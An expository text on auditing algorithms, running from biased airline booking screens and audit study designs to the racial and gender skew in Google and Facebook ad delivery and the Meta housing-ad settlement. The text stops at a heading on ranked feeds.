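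A subtle way to favour an airline is to choose criteria that suit its flights. If one airline's passengers change planes in Dallas and its rival's change in Atlanta, a rule that ranks Dallas connections higher helps the first airline without naming it. A cruder way is to penalise competitors directly. The Seventh Circuit's opinion in *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985) gives an invented example using United's system. A customer wants to fly from Denver to New York at about noon. Frontier has a flight at 12:00 and United has an otherwise identical one at 12:25. The screen shows the true times, but the system adds 30 minutes to Frontier's departure time when it ranks the flights, so United's comes first.

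In September 1982, The Christian Science Monitor's *Buying airline tickets requires a sharp eye for computer 'bias'* reported that most agents knew about the bias and had learned to search past it, and that the airlines admitted building it in. The bias still worked because a screen had room for only eight flights. An agent had to press a button to see the ninth, which seemed hardly worth doing for a customer who didn't mind when he flew. The court thought the advantage looked small but accepted that it brought the airlines that owned such systems millions of dollars in extra fares. New York Air, which began flying between La Guardia and Detroit in late 1981, found its flights at the bottom of the SABRE display, lost its bookings and gave up the route.

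An encoded assumption can therefore affect users even if they never come to see it as natural, as long as checking it takes some effort and most users usually have no strong reason to check.

American's responsibility was equally clear. Its president, Robert Crandall, told Congress in 1983 that the preferential display of American's flights was "the competitive raison d'etre" for having created the system. Sandvig and colleagues use the term "Crandall's complaint" for the question of why anyone would build and run an expensive algorithm if they weren't allowed to bias it in their own favour. The same question applies to any company that ranks its own products alongside other people's.

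### What became of the disclosure rule

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, answered Crandall in July 1984 with a rule that forbade airlines to bias the booking systems they owned, except against certain foreign airlines. United challenged the rule in court and lost. Sandvig and colleagues are most interested in the rule's disclosure clause, which required each system to give "any person upon request" its current criteria for ordering flights, the weight of each criterion, and the specifications its programmers had used to construct the algorithm.

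Rivals still complained. In 1986 Delta told the Department of Transportation, which had taken over the Board's duties, that American was supplying SABRE with flight times shorter than the real ones so that its flights would rank higher. If Delta was right, SABRE was using false data, which nobody could have discovered by reading the ranking formula, however fair the formula was. That year *Airline Computerized Reservation Systems*, a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, was still examining how much extra revenue airlines obtained from the booking systems they owned.

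The Department renewed the rules in 1992, but let most of them lapse in January 2004 and ended the ban on biased displays that July. The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) explains why. US airlines had sold their stakes in the systems, they were selling more tickets on their own websites, and the systems' power over them was shrinking. The Department did see a danger that systems would sell bias to airlines willing to pay for it. It kept the ban for six extra months mainly to give the industry notice. Travelers United, a consumer group, describes an agent's screen with two "sponsored" Delta flights at the top, neither of them at the requested time. (The disclosure clause had an odd afterlife in print, since the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) still included it.)

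The Federal Register's *Enhancing Airline Passenger Protections III* (2016) later introduced a weaker rule, which gives nobody the right to ask for the weights used to rank flights and was still in force in July 2026. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Airline Information Systems* (2016), a booking site may favour an airline if it discloses this at the top of the results and warns that the flights are not in neutral order. Otherwise, the flights that best match what the user asked for, such as the lowest fare, must come first.

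The nearest counterpart for web search is the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which has bound Google since March 2024. It forbids the largest platforms to rank their own services more favourably than similar services from other companies. In March 2025 the European Commission told Google that, in its preliminary view, Google Search was breaking this rule, and its examples included hotel booking and transport. The Act addresses Crandall's complaint much as the Board did, by not allowing the owner of a ranking to use it however it likes. But it does not let any member of the public ask for the formula.

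### Why one search proves little

Sandvig and colleagues also cited a Google example. In 2010 the economist Benjamin Edelman reported what appeared to be hard-coded rules that put Google's services first for some queries, although Google had said it would never use such rules. Google Health, for instance, always came first for the health terms he tried. This harmed Google's competitors, but a person looking up a symptom might have been just as happy with Google Health as with the Mayo Clinic, and so would have had no reason to suspect anything.

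Edelman could find that pattern by typing in searches, but other patterns are harder to see. In 2012 some women who posted videos on YouTube began marking them as "responses" to popular videos on topical subjects, with their own cleavage in the preview picture. YouTube's software was presumably more likely to recommend a response to people who had just watched the original. If the tactic had spread far enough, YouTube would have been recommending videos with pictures of breasts to people because they had watched videos about politics. No law forbids this, and no engineer intended it. A viewer who gets one such recommendation learns almost nothing from it, because it could have appeared for any number of reasons. The important facts are how often this happens and to whom. Sandvig and colleagues admit that nobody had measured this, so the example shows why an audit would be useful, but it doesn't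 show that YouTube did much harm.

### Testers and matching résumés

Social scientists already had a method for this sort of problem, the audit study. Economists in the research unit of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed it in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. One refusal proves little, because a landlord who turns away a Black applicant can always give another reason.

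Audit studies come in two main forms. In a correspondence test, researchers write résumés that show equal education and experience, put a name such as Emily on some and Lakisha on others, and randomly assign them to employers. If the résumés with names like Emily get more replies, the name is the likely reason, since nothing else differs systematically. In an in-person audit, hired testers apply for a flat, a mortgage or a job. This can detect discrimination that happens face to face, but any two testers differ in more than their race, and they may unintentionally produce the result they expect.

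Researchers use these studies in lawsuits, so the statistics are deliberately plain. Sandvig and colleagues say that even a lawyer or judge can understand them.

Audit studies are ethically uncomfortable because researchers deceive people, waste the time of honest landlords as well as dishonest ones, and try to show that some unwitting participants are behaving immorally or even illegally. Researchers accept this because the Belmont Report, the basic American statement of research ethics, allows them to weigh such harms against the value of the knowledge, which has to be considerable. In 2001 a professor at Columbia's business school wrote to New York restaurants falsely claiming that they had given him food poisoning, in order to study customer service. His dean called it "an egregious error in judgment", and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued.

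Moving the audit method online changes its target. The early housing audits estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, and no particular landlord mattered much. But Google had as much as 98 per cent of the search market in some countries, so an audit of search engines there is an audit of Google, which can fight back. Sandvig and colleagues compare such audits to investigative reporting or a prosecutor's inquiry.

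### Five designs

Sandvig and his colleagues set out five ways to audit an algorithm. We can compare them by considering how each would test the suspicion that a hotel-booking site offers a discount less often to people from poor districts than to people from rich ones.

In a code audit, the researcher reads the site's algorithm without interacting with the running site or its users. The 1984 rule made this possible for airline booking systems. Internet companies would disclose their code only if forced to, and spammers would study it as eagerly as researchers. Even Reddit, which published its code, held back the part that protects its voting from automated accounts. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale suggested that companies could instead give their algorithms to trusted experts who would keep them secret.

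Sandvig and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because a person can read the code of a large system and still not know what it will do. A programmer is unlikely to write a line telling the computer to discriminate against people who aren't white. The hotel site's code might simply give the discount to visitors who booked twice in the past year. If 10 per cent of visitors from rich districts and 7 per cent from poor ones have done that, the discount will be less common among the poor because of a difference in the customer records, which the code doesn't show. A formula with dozens of variables is even harder to predict without putting numbers into it. Expert programmers disagreed sharply in public about what Reddit's published ranking code did, and some tried to find out by feeding it data.

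This view is more pessimistic than the defence of reading code that the same four researchers published two years later, but a rule can be readable, as Fleck's was, without revealing whom it will harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, considers code audits useful for helping regulators find out what objective a machine-learning system optimises, which is hard to infer from outside. Regulators may also have legal powers to demand code, which academics lack.

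In a noninvasive user audit, the researcher asks users which offers they saw, or asks them to share their searches and results, without interfering with the site. The company has little to object to, but the evidence is weak. People from poor districts may report fewer discounts because of where they live, when they travel or which hotels they look at, and these factors are not randomly assigned. Recruiting enough people from every relevant group is expensive, and the study will miss discrimination against any group it leaves out. Users may also misremember what they saw. When researchers on other subjects checked survey answers against what people had done, they found error rates as high as 50 per cent, especially where one answer sounds more respectable, as with voting. Software that saved each page would help, though people may not want to share pages about their health or debts.

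In a scraping audit, a script sends the site many requests and records the replies, with no users involved. A journalist at *The Atlantic* counted 76,897 micro-genres of film on Netflix this way, among them "Critically-acclaimed Emotional Underdog Movies". The method suits questions about what a site publicly contains. It would reveal little about the hotel discount, because the script doesn't behave like a customer from any district and the researcher varies nothing about it. Scraping costs little money, but websites' terms of service often forbid it, and some scholarly associations tell their members to obey those terms. One of the four researchers also received legal advice that scraping almost certainly broke the US law against unauthorised access to computers.

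A sock puppet audit uses programs that pose as users. The researcher might create accounts that are identical except for a randomly assigned home address. Any difference in discounts is then probably due to the address. Researchers can also give puppets traits that real people may not wish to discuss, such as being poor or HIV-positive. Of the five designs, this one is the closest to the résumé studies and scientifically the best for a question like the hotel discount. It carries the same legal risk as scraping, and researchers could also be accused of feeding the company false data. If the site learns from its users, enough puppets could also change the behaviour under study. Sandvig and colleagues expect the puppets to have little effect on a large platform, but they list how many can be used safely as an open question. They think few companies would agree to such an audit, except perhaps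 one that has nothing to hide and wants publicity.

Sandvig and colleagues prefer a crowdsourced audit, which uses people instead of programs. Researchers recruit a large number of testers, perhaps through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The testers perform set tasks on the site and report what they see. If they search from where they live, the audit can be done without deceiving anyone. The main drawback is the expense of paying testers, which researchers could avoid by using volunteers. Sandvig and colleagues found a rough precedent in BiddingForTravel, a forum where customers of the travel site Priceline shared their hotel bids. Members came to suspect that the "average bid" Priceline displayed as advice was false.

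Sandvig and colleagues prefer paid testers to automated ones largely for legal reasons. Using a program to pose as a user may break the law, but paying people to run the same tests apparently does not. They call this absurd and want legal exceptions for audits in the public interest, along with funding for a permanent "algorithm observatory". Their goal, which they call "regulation toward auditability", is for the government to ensure that outsiders can test a platform even if they cannot read its code.

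Audits with human testers are scientifically weaker than audits with sock puppets. The objection to in-person housing audits applies here too, since two workers with years of browsing history differ in many ways. Researchers can randomly assign search terms to workers, but not the districts they live in, so for the hotel discount the design is not much better than a well-run user audit. Workers could pretend to live elsewhere, but then they would be supplying false data, as puppets do. Their one advantage over puppets is that their accounts have a history, so the results show how the site treats its customers rather than how it treats newly created accounts.

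### How many trials it takes

Sandvig and colleagues expected that a few research assistants testing a site by hand would never produce enough data. A standard calculation supports this. Suppose the hotel site offers the discount on 10 per cent of visits from rich districts and 7 per cent of visits from poor ones. With 100 visits from each, a researcher would expect to see 10 and 7 discounts respectively. But the standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is about 4 percentage points, so a 3-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference. An audit of this size would detect the gap only about 12 per cent of the time.

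Researchers commonly accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is no gap, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. To achieve both, the gap must be about 2.8 standard errors wide, which is the sum of 1.96 for the first requirement and 0.84 for the second. The number of visits needed from each group is then:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.93) ÷ (0.10 − 0.07)² ≈ 1,350

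That makes 2,700 visits in all, which would take hired testers 135 hours at three minutes each. Halving the gap more than quadruples the number of visits needed, so if the rates were 10 and 8.5 per cent, the audit would need about 5,850 visits per group.

These figures hold only if each visit is a separate piece of evidence. Fifty accounts that each load the page 54 times also make 2,700 visits, but if the site decides once per account whether to offer the discount, the researcher has a sample of only 50.

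A large audit can also mislead if the researcher measures too many things. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, warns that auditors can almost always find some measure by which a system looks unfair, while companies can find one by which it looks fair. If an auditor tries 20 independent measures on a fair system, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. Auditors can avoid this by choosing the measure beforehand.

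### Compared with what?

The résumé studies rest on the standard that equally qualified applicants should get equal treatment. The hotel audit works similarly, because it compares two groups of visitors with each other, so nobody has to know how many discounts would be right. Gillespie's objection that a charge of bias presumes an unbiased judgement nobody has is therefore much weaker against audits of this kind. It still applies in part, since somebody must decide which differences between customers may count. For example, the hotel company could reply that rewarding loyal customers is fair, even though more of them live in rich districts.

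The objection has more force when the complaint is about content. Bandy describes an audit of Google Search in which the news items leaned slightly to the left, while Google's ranking moved the average lean of the page slightly to the right. Politicians from either party could accurately cite this audit as evidence of bias, depending on whether they compared the news with a perfectly balanced page or the ranked page with the same page before ranking.

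Another early audit compared Google's image results for various occupations with US labour statistics, and found that the pictures exaggerated gender stereotypes. Labour statistics are only one sensible yardstick. If women make up 40 per cent of a profession but appear in 30 per cent of the photographs of it on the web and 35 per cent of the search results, the results understate their share of the profession by 5 points and overstate their share of the photographs by the same amount. Someone who wants search results to encourage girls to enter the profession might ask for 50 per cent.

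Sandvig and colleagues concede at the end of their paper that a financial auditor can compare a company's books with accepted practice, but no such "accounting standard" exists for algorithms. They hope that audits will start an argument about how society wants algorithms to behave. Bandy asks every auditor to state a compelling baseline, which may come from statistics or from a theory of justice. Stating the baseline is an improvement because it makes the auditor's choice visible, but people who reject the theory will still reject the audit.

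A regulator can also decide which order of results is best. The current American airline rule treats the best order as the one that fits what the user asked for. This works for fares, since everyone agrees that $200 comes before $250. It would not have helped with a search for "Santorum", because people disagreed about what the user was asking for. Even for flights, the rule lets each site choose its own default order, provided it isn't deceptive, and people who accept the default may never think about it.

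Without an agreed standard, an audit may not end a dispute. Geiger et al. (2024) found that none of the audits they studied resolved the issue that concerned the people involved. They still consider the audits successful in a sense, because they allowed wider negotiation over how institutions use algorithms.

### What auditors went on to study

In a 2021 review, Bandy screened more than 500 papers and found 62 audits of systems that affect the public. Of these, 29 looked mainly for distortion, such as a political slant in search results, and 21 for discrimination. Only 7 looked for misjudgement and 5 for exploitation, such as the improper use of personal data.

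Bandy revised the five designs while counting them. He left out studies of how people experience an algorithm, reasoning that they examine human behaviour, and so dropped the noninvasive user audit as a method. He added the "carrier puppet", a false user whose actions reach real people, as when a researcher buys an advertisement to see who gets it. Such a test may affect strangers, which is an ethical problem that ordinary puppets mostly don't raise.

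Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021) narrowed the definition further in *Auditing Algorithms*, a later work with the same main title, which Sandvig and Karahalios co-wrote. They define an audit as repeatedly querying an algorithm and observing its output to draw conclusions about its workings and possible effects. This definition excludes reading code and surveying users. They also stress that platforms often change without notice and leave no record of what people saw, so an audit done last year may describe a system that no longer exists.

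The largest of these reviews, *WEIRD Audits?* by Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), covers 176 audits of online platforms published up to the end of 2024. Urman and colleagues found the name "carrier puppet" confusing and called the method "repurposing". They also stopped separating scraping from sock puppets, because modern websites are so complicated that even simple scraping often requires software that imitates a person's browser. Instead, they classify these audits by whether the researcher simulated a particular kind of user, which they call personalised scraping. The categories in the two reviews therefore match only roughly, and some studies used more than one method.

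| Method | Bandy, 62 audits | Urman and colleagues, 176 audits |
|---|---|---|
| Direct or non-personalised scraping | 30 | 87 |
| Sock puppets or personalised scraping | 12 | 48 |
| Crowdsourcing | 16 | 32 |
| Carrier puppets or repurposing | 3 | 10 |
| Code audit | 4 | 1 |
| Experiments by the platform itself | Not counted | 3 |

Most auditors did not follow the advice of 2014. Crowdsourcing accounts for about a quarter of the audits in the first review and under a fifth in the second. About half the audits in each review used the simplest kind of scraping, which cannot isolate a cause. Cost is one plausible reason. Code audits fall to one in the second review, a study of open-source news apps, partly because Urman and colleagues left out systems that the public cannot use directly, such as those in criminal justice. Bandy had hoped for more code audits, and pointed out that Wikipedia and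 the search engine DuckDuckGo publish code that anyone can inspect.

The audits in both reviews concentrated heavily on Google. Of the 62 audits Bandy reviewed, 30 covered Google, and 67 of the 176 in the later review covered Google Search alone. YouTube came next in the later review with 31, while TikTok had 5 and Instagram 2. Search engines are important, but they are also easy to audit because anyone can type in a query without an account. Bandy asked researchers to repeat old audits and to do more work on advertising, on Twitter, LinkedIn and TikTok, and on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. By 2024 the categories were still fairly crude, and 32 of the 38 studies that considered gender treated it as binary.

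Researchers can also overlook a problem because they never thought to test for it. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) argue that formal audits have serious blind spots and that some harms come to light only when ordinary people use a system every day. Cryer and Zamen, for example, had no research design when they showed the problem with the Hewlett-Packard camera in their video, using only their own two faces. Researchers can learn what to look for from complaints like theirs, then use a formal audit to establish how common the problem is.

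Urman and colleagues' title refers to a geographical gap in the audits. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, a description psychologists apply to the people they usually study. The United States figured in 100 of the 176 audits, and Germany, the next most common country, in 24. The same algorithm can produce quite different results in another country because it has different material to choose from. Three-quarters of the audits examined content in English, five in Mandarin Chinese and none in Hindi, which has about 600 million speakers.

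## Advertisements sorted by race and gender

Audits of online advertising helped to change the system they tested, which few audits do. Over a decade, each main study ruled out an explanation that the previous one had left open. The audits began with searches for people's names.

### "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?"

In 2012, a Google search for Latanya Sweeney, who taught at Harvard, brought up an advertisement suggesting that she had an arrest record. Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records, had placed the ad, although its database contained no arrest record for her. It did contain one for a Kristen Sparrow, but a search for that name produced no ad from the company.

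In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) tested whether such ads appeared more often with names associated with one race. She chose 63 first names given mostly to Black babies or mostly to white babies, nearly all from earlier studies of birth records, and collected 2,184 full names of real people with those first names. Among the people whose photographs she could find, 88 per cent of those with Black-associated names were Black, and 96 per cent of those with white-associated names were white. She searched for each full name once on Google and once on the Reuters news site, which carried Google's ads, and cleared her browser's history each time.

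| Site and type of name | Instant Checkmate ads | Ads suggesting an arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters, Black-associated | 488 | 291 (60%) |
| Reuters, white-associated | 638 | 308 (48%) |
| Google, Black-associated | 366 | 335 (92%) |
| Google, white-associated | 66 | 53 (80%) |

On Reuters, 53 per cent of these ads mentioned an arrest. If race made no difference, about 260 of the 488 ads for Black-associated names would have mentioned one, but 291 did. A chi-squared test combines such gaps into one number, which was 14.32 for Reuters. Chance alone would produce a number that high less than once in 1,000 tries. The number for Google was 7.71, which chance would produce or exceed less than once in 100 tries.

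The test treats every search as independent, although the searches shared a few dozen first names and results varied a lot between names. On Reuters, Dustin, a white-associated name, brought up an arrest ad 81 per cent of the time, and Imani, a Black-associated one, only 25 per cent. Sweeney also applied a US employment regulators' rule that treats a practice as suspect if one group does less than 80 per cent as well as another. Neutral ads made up 40 per cent of the ads for Black-associated names and 52 per cent for white-associated ones, a ratio of 77 per cent. However, the company passes if the rule is applied to arrest ads, which made up 48 per cent for white-associated names and 60 per cent for Black-associated ones, a ratio of about 81 per cent.

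The table shows a wider gap that Sweeney did not test. On Google, Instant Checkmate's ads appeared for 44 per cent of the Black-associated names and 5 per cent of the white-associated ones. Some of the gap may come from how she collected the data, since she searched for some names by hand and others with software.

She could not determine who was responsible. Google let an advertiser supply several texts for the same search. It showed them equally often at first, then favoured whichever text people clicked more. Suppose people click a neutral text 2 per cent of the time for all names, and an arrest text 3 per cent of the time for Black-associated names and 2 per cent for others. If the software shows each text in proportion to its click rate, the arrest text will appear 60 per cent of the time for Black-associated names and 50 per cent for others. If it always shows the more popular text,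 the arrest text will appear every time for Black-associated names. Nobody at either company has to intend this, or even know that the names differ by race.

The explanation is plausible but untested. Most full names are rare, so the software would have needed to pool clicks from similar names to learn much. Instant Checkmate might also have supplied more arrest texts for Black-associated names. Its founders denied this and told Sweeney that they had assigned the same texts to groups of last names, not first names. She could not check their account.

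### How Facebook delivers an advertisement

To separate the advertiser's part from the platform's, one has to know what each of them decides. On Facebook, the advertiser supplies the text and image, chooses an audience, sets a budget and picks an objective, such as clicks or views. Facebook then decides who in that audience sees the ad. Each time a user has a free slot on the screen, the software runs an auction among all the ads aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that determines the winner:

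total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the software's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants. Facebook usually also sets the bid for the advertiser, within the advertiser's budget.

Suppose an employer bids $1 per click, and the software predicts that 3 per cent of men and 2 per cent of women will click. Leaving ad quality aside, showing the ad is worth 3 cents for a man and 2 cents for a woman. If the best competing ad is worth 2.5 cents for everyone, only men see the employer's ad. In practice the value of competing ads varies, so audiences are less extreme, but an auction can still turn a small difference in predictions into a large difference in who sees the ad.

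Prices can also skew an ad's audience, even when the software predicts the same click rate for men and women. If it expects 3 per cent of both to click, but a cosmetics company has raised the price of reaching a woman to 3.5 cents, the employer again reaches only men. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, found this effect by running one ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55 per cent of the audience at the lowest budgets and less than 45 per cent at the highest.

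### One audience, one budget, different ads

Ali and colleagues therefore kept the budget constant in their other experiments. They varied only the content of the ads, running each set at the same time and targeting the same kind of audience so that every ad faced the same competition. Over 75 per cent of the people shown a bodybuilding ad were men, and over 90 per cent of those shown a cosmetics ad were women. Most of the difference came from the image. When the researchers swapped the two images after six and a half hours, the proportions reversed within an hour, although men and women were clicking about as often as before.

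This suggested that Facebook's software was classifying the images itself rather than relying on who clicked. To check, the researchers made pictures that were 98 per cent transparent, which looked like blank white squares to people but could still be read by a computer. In a test aimed at all US users, the audience for ads with invisible pictures of stereotypically male subjects was about 58 per cent men, compared with 44 per cent for ads with stereotypically female subjects. Viewers' reactions to the pictures could not have caused this difference, because viewers could not see them.

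Facebook did not report the race of an ad's viewers, so the researchers inferred it from location. They took voter records from North Carolina, which list race, and uploaded lists of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. They could then estimate how many viewers were white from Facebook's report on where people saw the ad.

They advertised 11 types of job, each with five different pictures. The audience for lumber jobs was over 90 per cent male and over 70 per cent white, while the audience for janitor jobs was over 65 per cent female and over 75 per cent Black. Women made up 85 per cent of the audience for supermarket cashier jobs, and Black users made up 75 per cent of the audience for taxi jobs.

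The researchers ran each housing ad twice, switching which regions supplied the white voters, in case people in one city wanted cheaper homes. The estimated white share of the audience ranged from 27 per cent for luxury rentals to 49 per cent for cheap houses to buy. An ad unrelated to housing also reached mostly Black users, so the evidence of a skew is the gap between ads that should have had the same audience, not the luxury figure alone.

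In an earlier lawsuit, Facebook had called its advertisers "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". These results make that claim hard to accept. The advertiser chooses the picture, but an employer who uses a picture of a lumberjack in an ad for lumberjacks has not asked Facebook to leave out women.

### Pizza drivers and grocery drivers

Facebook could also have argued that if more men than women in the audience are qualified to be lumberjacks, software that looks for qualified people will find mostly men, as would a fair recruiter. The lumber result would be expected from either a fair system or a biased one, so it cannot distinguish between them.

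Imana, Korolova and Heidemann explain in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) that Title VII, the main US law against employment discrimination, lets advertisers prefer people who have qualifications the job really requires. It is unclear whether the law covers advertising platforms, but if it does, a platform could use this exception to justify showing a job ad to a skewed audience.

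They therefore advertised pairs of jobs that needed similar qualifications but employed different proportions of men and women. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, where 98 per cent of drivers were male, and at Instacart, where more than half were female. The other pairs were for software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and for sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller. If the two advertisements in a pair reached different audiences, qualifications could not be the reason.

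On Facebook, the audiences differed in all nine runs, three for each pair of ads, and in the same direction as the companies' existing workforces. For example, more women saw the Netflix ad than the Nvidia ad. The researchers had asked Facebook to find people likely to apply, so Facebook could have said that it was only doing what the employer wanted. They ran the ads again and asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible. The skew shrank but remained significant in at least two of the three runs for each pair.

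On LinkedIn, only one of the nine runs showed a significant difference, and it was in the opposite direction from the one expected. But LinkedIn does not report viewers' gender, so the researchers had to infer it from counties, and LinkedIn hid the county for roughly a third or more of the views. In one run, women made up 49 per cent of the known views of the Domino's ad and 54 per cent of those of the Instacart ad. With only 900 views between the two ads, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in nine. The study therefore does not rule out a small skew on LinkedIn.

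### Does delivery follow people's interests?

Facebook's general defence, as quoted by Ali and colleagues, was that "we try to show people the ads that are most pertinent to them". This is reasonable for some products. In their study, the audience for an ad for the year's best country albums was an estimated 80 per cent white, compared with 13 per cent for an ad for hip-hop albums and 45 per cent for one for albums in general. If tastes differ that much, most people who were not shown one of these ads missed little that would have interested them.

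However, ads do not always go to the people most interested in them. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker had earlier advertised careers in science and technology, and their ads reached more men than women, even though women who saw them were more likely to click. This was probably because other advertisers were bidding more to reach women, which raised the price of showing them ads.

Clicks are also poor evidence of preference when software determines who sees an ad. Suppose 2 per cent of both men and women would click on a job ad, and the software has shown it to 9,000 men and 1,000 women. It will have recorded clicks from 180 men and 20 women. A program that selects more people like those 200 will select mostly men, repeating the imbalance. Dividing clicks by views would show that the two groups were equally interested.

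The best test would be to show the ad to a random part of the audience. If women then clicked as often as men, the prediction that they would click less was wrong. If they did click less, the prediction was right, although the difference might still reflect years in which few women saw ads for such jobs. Facebook could easily run this test, but outside advertisers cannot, because Facebook chooses which members of their audience see the ad.

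The comparison of Domino's with Instacart does not settle the matter either, because it rules out differences in qualifications but not in tastes. Women may on average prefer delivering groceries to delivering pizza. But for jobs and housing, the defence fails even when the predictions are right on average, because they still hide ads from people who would want to see them. Those people may miss out on a job or a home, whereas an irrelevant ad wastes only a second or two. Users could not correct the predictions either, because Facebook, as Ali and colleagues point out, let them delete interests it had attributed to them but gave them no control over its guesses about what did not interest them.

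### The settlement with Meta

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development had accused Facebook of housing discrimination, and the case passed to the Justice Department. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Facebook's parent company, by then renamed Meta, and announced a settlement the same day. According to the department's case summary, Meta paid $115,054, the largest penalty the Fair Housing Act then allowed. Meta also stopped offering housing advertisers its "Special Ad Audience" tool, which found users who resembled a list the advertiser supplied, and agreed to change how it delivered housing ads. The Justice Department said a court would oversee the changes until 27 June 2026.

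Meta calls the new method the Variance Reduction System. It works in four steps:

1. Meta takes everyone in the ad's target audience and counts all the ads they saw in the past 30 days. It calculates what share of those views went to each sex and each racial group.
2. Once the new ad is running, Meta calculates the same shares for that ad alone.
3. It adds up the differences between the two sets of shares and halves the total. If men and women each had 50 per cent of the earlier views, and the new ad's views are 40 per cent men and 60 per cent women, the result is (10 + 10) ÷ 2 = 10 per cent.
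4. Software raises or lowers the ad's bids for particular users to reduce this number.

In the earlier example, the employer's ad was worth 2 cents for a woman and lost to an ad worth 2.5 cents. Raising the employer's bid by 30 per cent makes the ad worth 2.6 cents, so it wins.

Meta estimates race from people's surnames and postcodes. The software that adjusts the bids receives only a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement for the ad, not any individual's race or sex. It therefore has to learn to favour one group without a label for that group, much as the software in Sandvig and colleagues' surveillance scenario could learn to select by race.

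The settlement required that, among housing ads with at least 1,000 views, 91.7 per cent be within 10 per cent for sex and 81 per cent for estimated race. These targets also encode an assumption that the past month's advertising is the right standard. If the men in an audience had seen twice as many ads that month as the same number of women, the system would aim to give men two-thirds of the views.

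### Testing the remedy

In 2025, Imana and colleagues published the first independent test of the system. They could not run a housing ad without it, because Meta requires advertisers to label such ads. Instead, they ran 36 pairs of ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each pair was the same ad with and without the housing label.

The racial difference was above 10 per cent in all 18 pairs used to measure it without the label, but with the label it was below 10 per cent in all 18 and below 5 per cent in 15. Most of the unlabelled ads were already within 5 per cent for sex, so there was little to correct. The racial result is impressive, but the researchers could not see Meta's baseline and estimated it by averaging the audiences of the labelled ads. Labelled ads would naturally be close to their own average. The test therefore shows that the system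 makes the audiences of different ads much more alike, but not that they match the standard in the settlement.

The labelled ads also reached about 10 per cent fewer people for the same money, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12 per cent. Higher bids would explain some of this. The system can also reduce a difference between groups by bidding less for the group that sees an ad more. In four of six comparisons with the hair product ad, both groups saw less of it than before.

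Some of the settlement's terms allow worse results than these. The targets are based on views, not people, so an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times gets a perfect score. Every ad also counts equally, however many views it has. Imana and colleagues calculated from Meta's data on political ads that, if the 19 per cent of ads allowed to miss the racial target were the most viewed ones, 79 per cent of all views could escape correction. They do not say that Meta has done this.

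Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it seems to have much less effect. Without a label, the hair product ad's audience was 60 to 65 per cent Black. The housing label reduced that share to about 44 per cent, but the job and credit labels reduced it only to between 55 and 60 per cent. The three labels do not cover education, although the paper cites a 2024 audit that found evidence of racial bias in how Meta delivered ads for universities.

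The researchers also tried a simpler remedy, splitting a $20 budget into separate $5 campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. These generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. Housing advertisers could not run such campaigns themselves, because the settlement forbids Meta from letting them target ads by race or sex. Meta could run them on the advertisers' behalf, using the estimates it already makes. That would mean openly sorting people by race to treat them more equally, which some would object to on principle.

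### Audits with the platform's help

Sweeney only had to run searches, but the audits of Facebook all relied on buying ads and looking at who saw them. This method is expensive. Ali and colleagues spent over $8,500, and the 2021 study of job ads cost nearly $5,000. The method also shows only the result of the auction, not the predictions that went into it. In 2021, Imana and colleagues discussed other researchers' proposal for a "cooperative audit", in which the platform knows about the audit and gives the auditor special access, under rules that protect the auditor's independence. They warned that advertisers might pose as auditors to gain an advantage over competitors. In a 2025 paper, they suggested letting auditors see what the software calculates when it values an ad. An auditor could then compare the predictions for men and women directly, without accounting for the effect of competing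 advertisers.

Privacy is the difficulty, because predictions about what people will click can reveal a good deal about them. LinkedIn's existing precautions hindered research and did little to protect privacy. The 2021 study lost much of its data because LinkedIn hid counties with very few viewers. LinkedIn also hid the size of small audiences, but the researchers got around this by combining several queries.

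Many researchers prefer differential privacy, which adds random noise to each answer so that nobody can tell whether any one person is in the data. *The Accountability Paradox* (2025) proposes that regulators could require platforms to offer it, with a limit on how much each researcher can learn in total, but acknowledges that the noise can hide small but important effects in minority groups. At one fairly strict setting, a standard method changes a count by about 14 in either direction. That hardly matters if 10,000 people in a group saw an ad, but if only 40 did, the auditor may learn almost nothing about them, and the people an audit is meant to protect are often in the smaller group.

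A reviewer with access is not necessarily independent either. Under the settlement, Meta proposes and pays the outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, subject to the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculates the percentages from tables of totals that Meta supplies. It cannot see the underlying data and does not run test ads, so it can catch arithmetic errors but would have trouble noticing if the totals themselves were wrong. Imana and colleagues recommend that such reviewers also buy ads of their own.

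## Ranked feeds on Facebook, X and YouTube

In the early 2010s, many Facebook users did not know that software chose which of their friends' posts they saw. To them the News Feed, the list of posts on Facebook's home page, looked like a plain record of what their friends had been doing. Most of the large experiments on ranked feeds study what the selection changes, usually in politics, rather than whether people notice it.

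### What Facebook had left out

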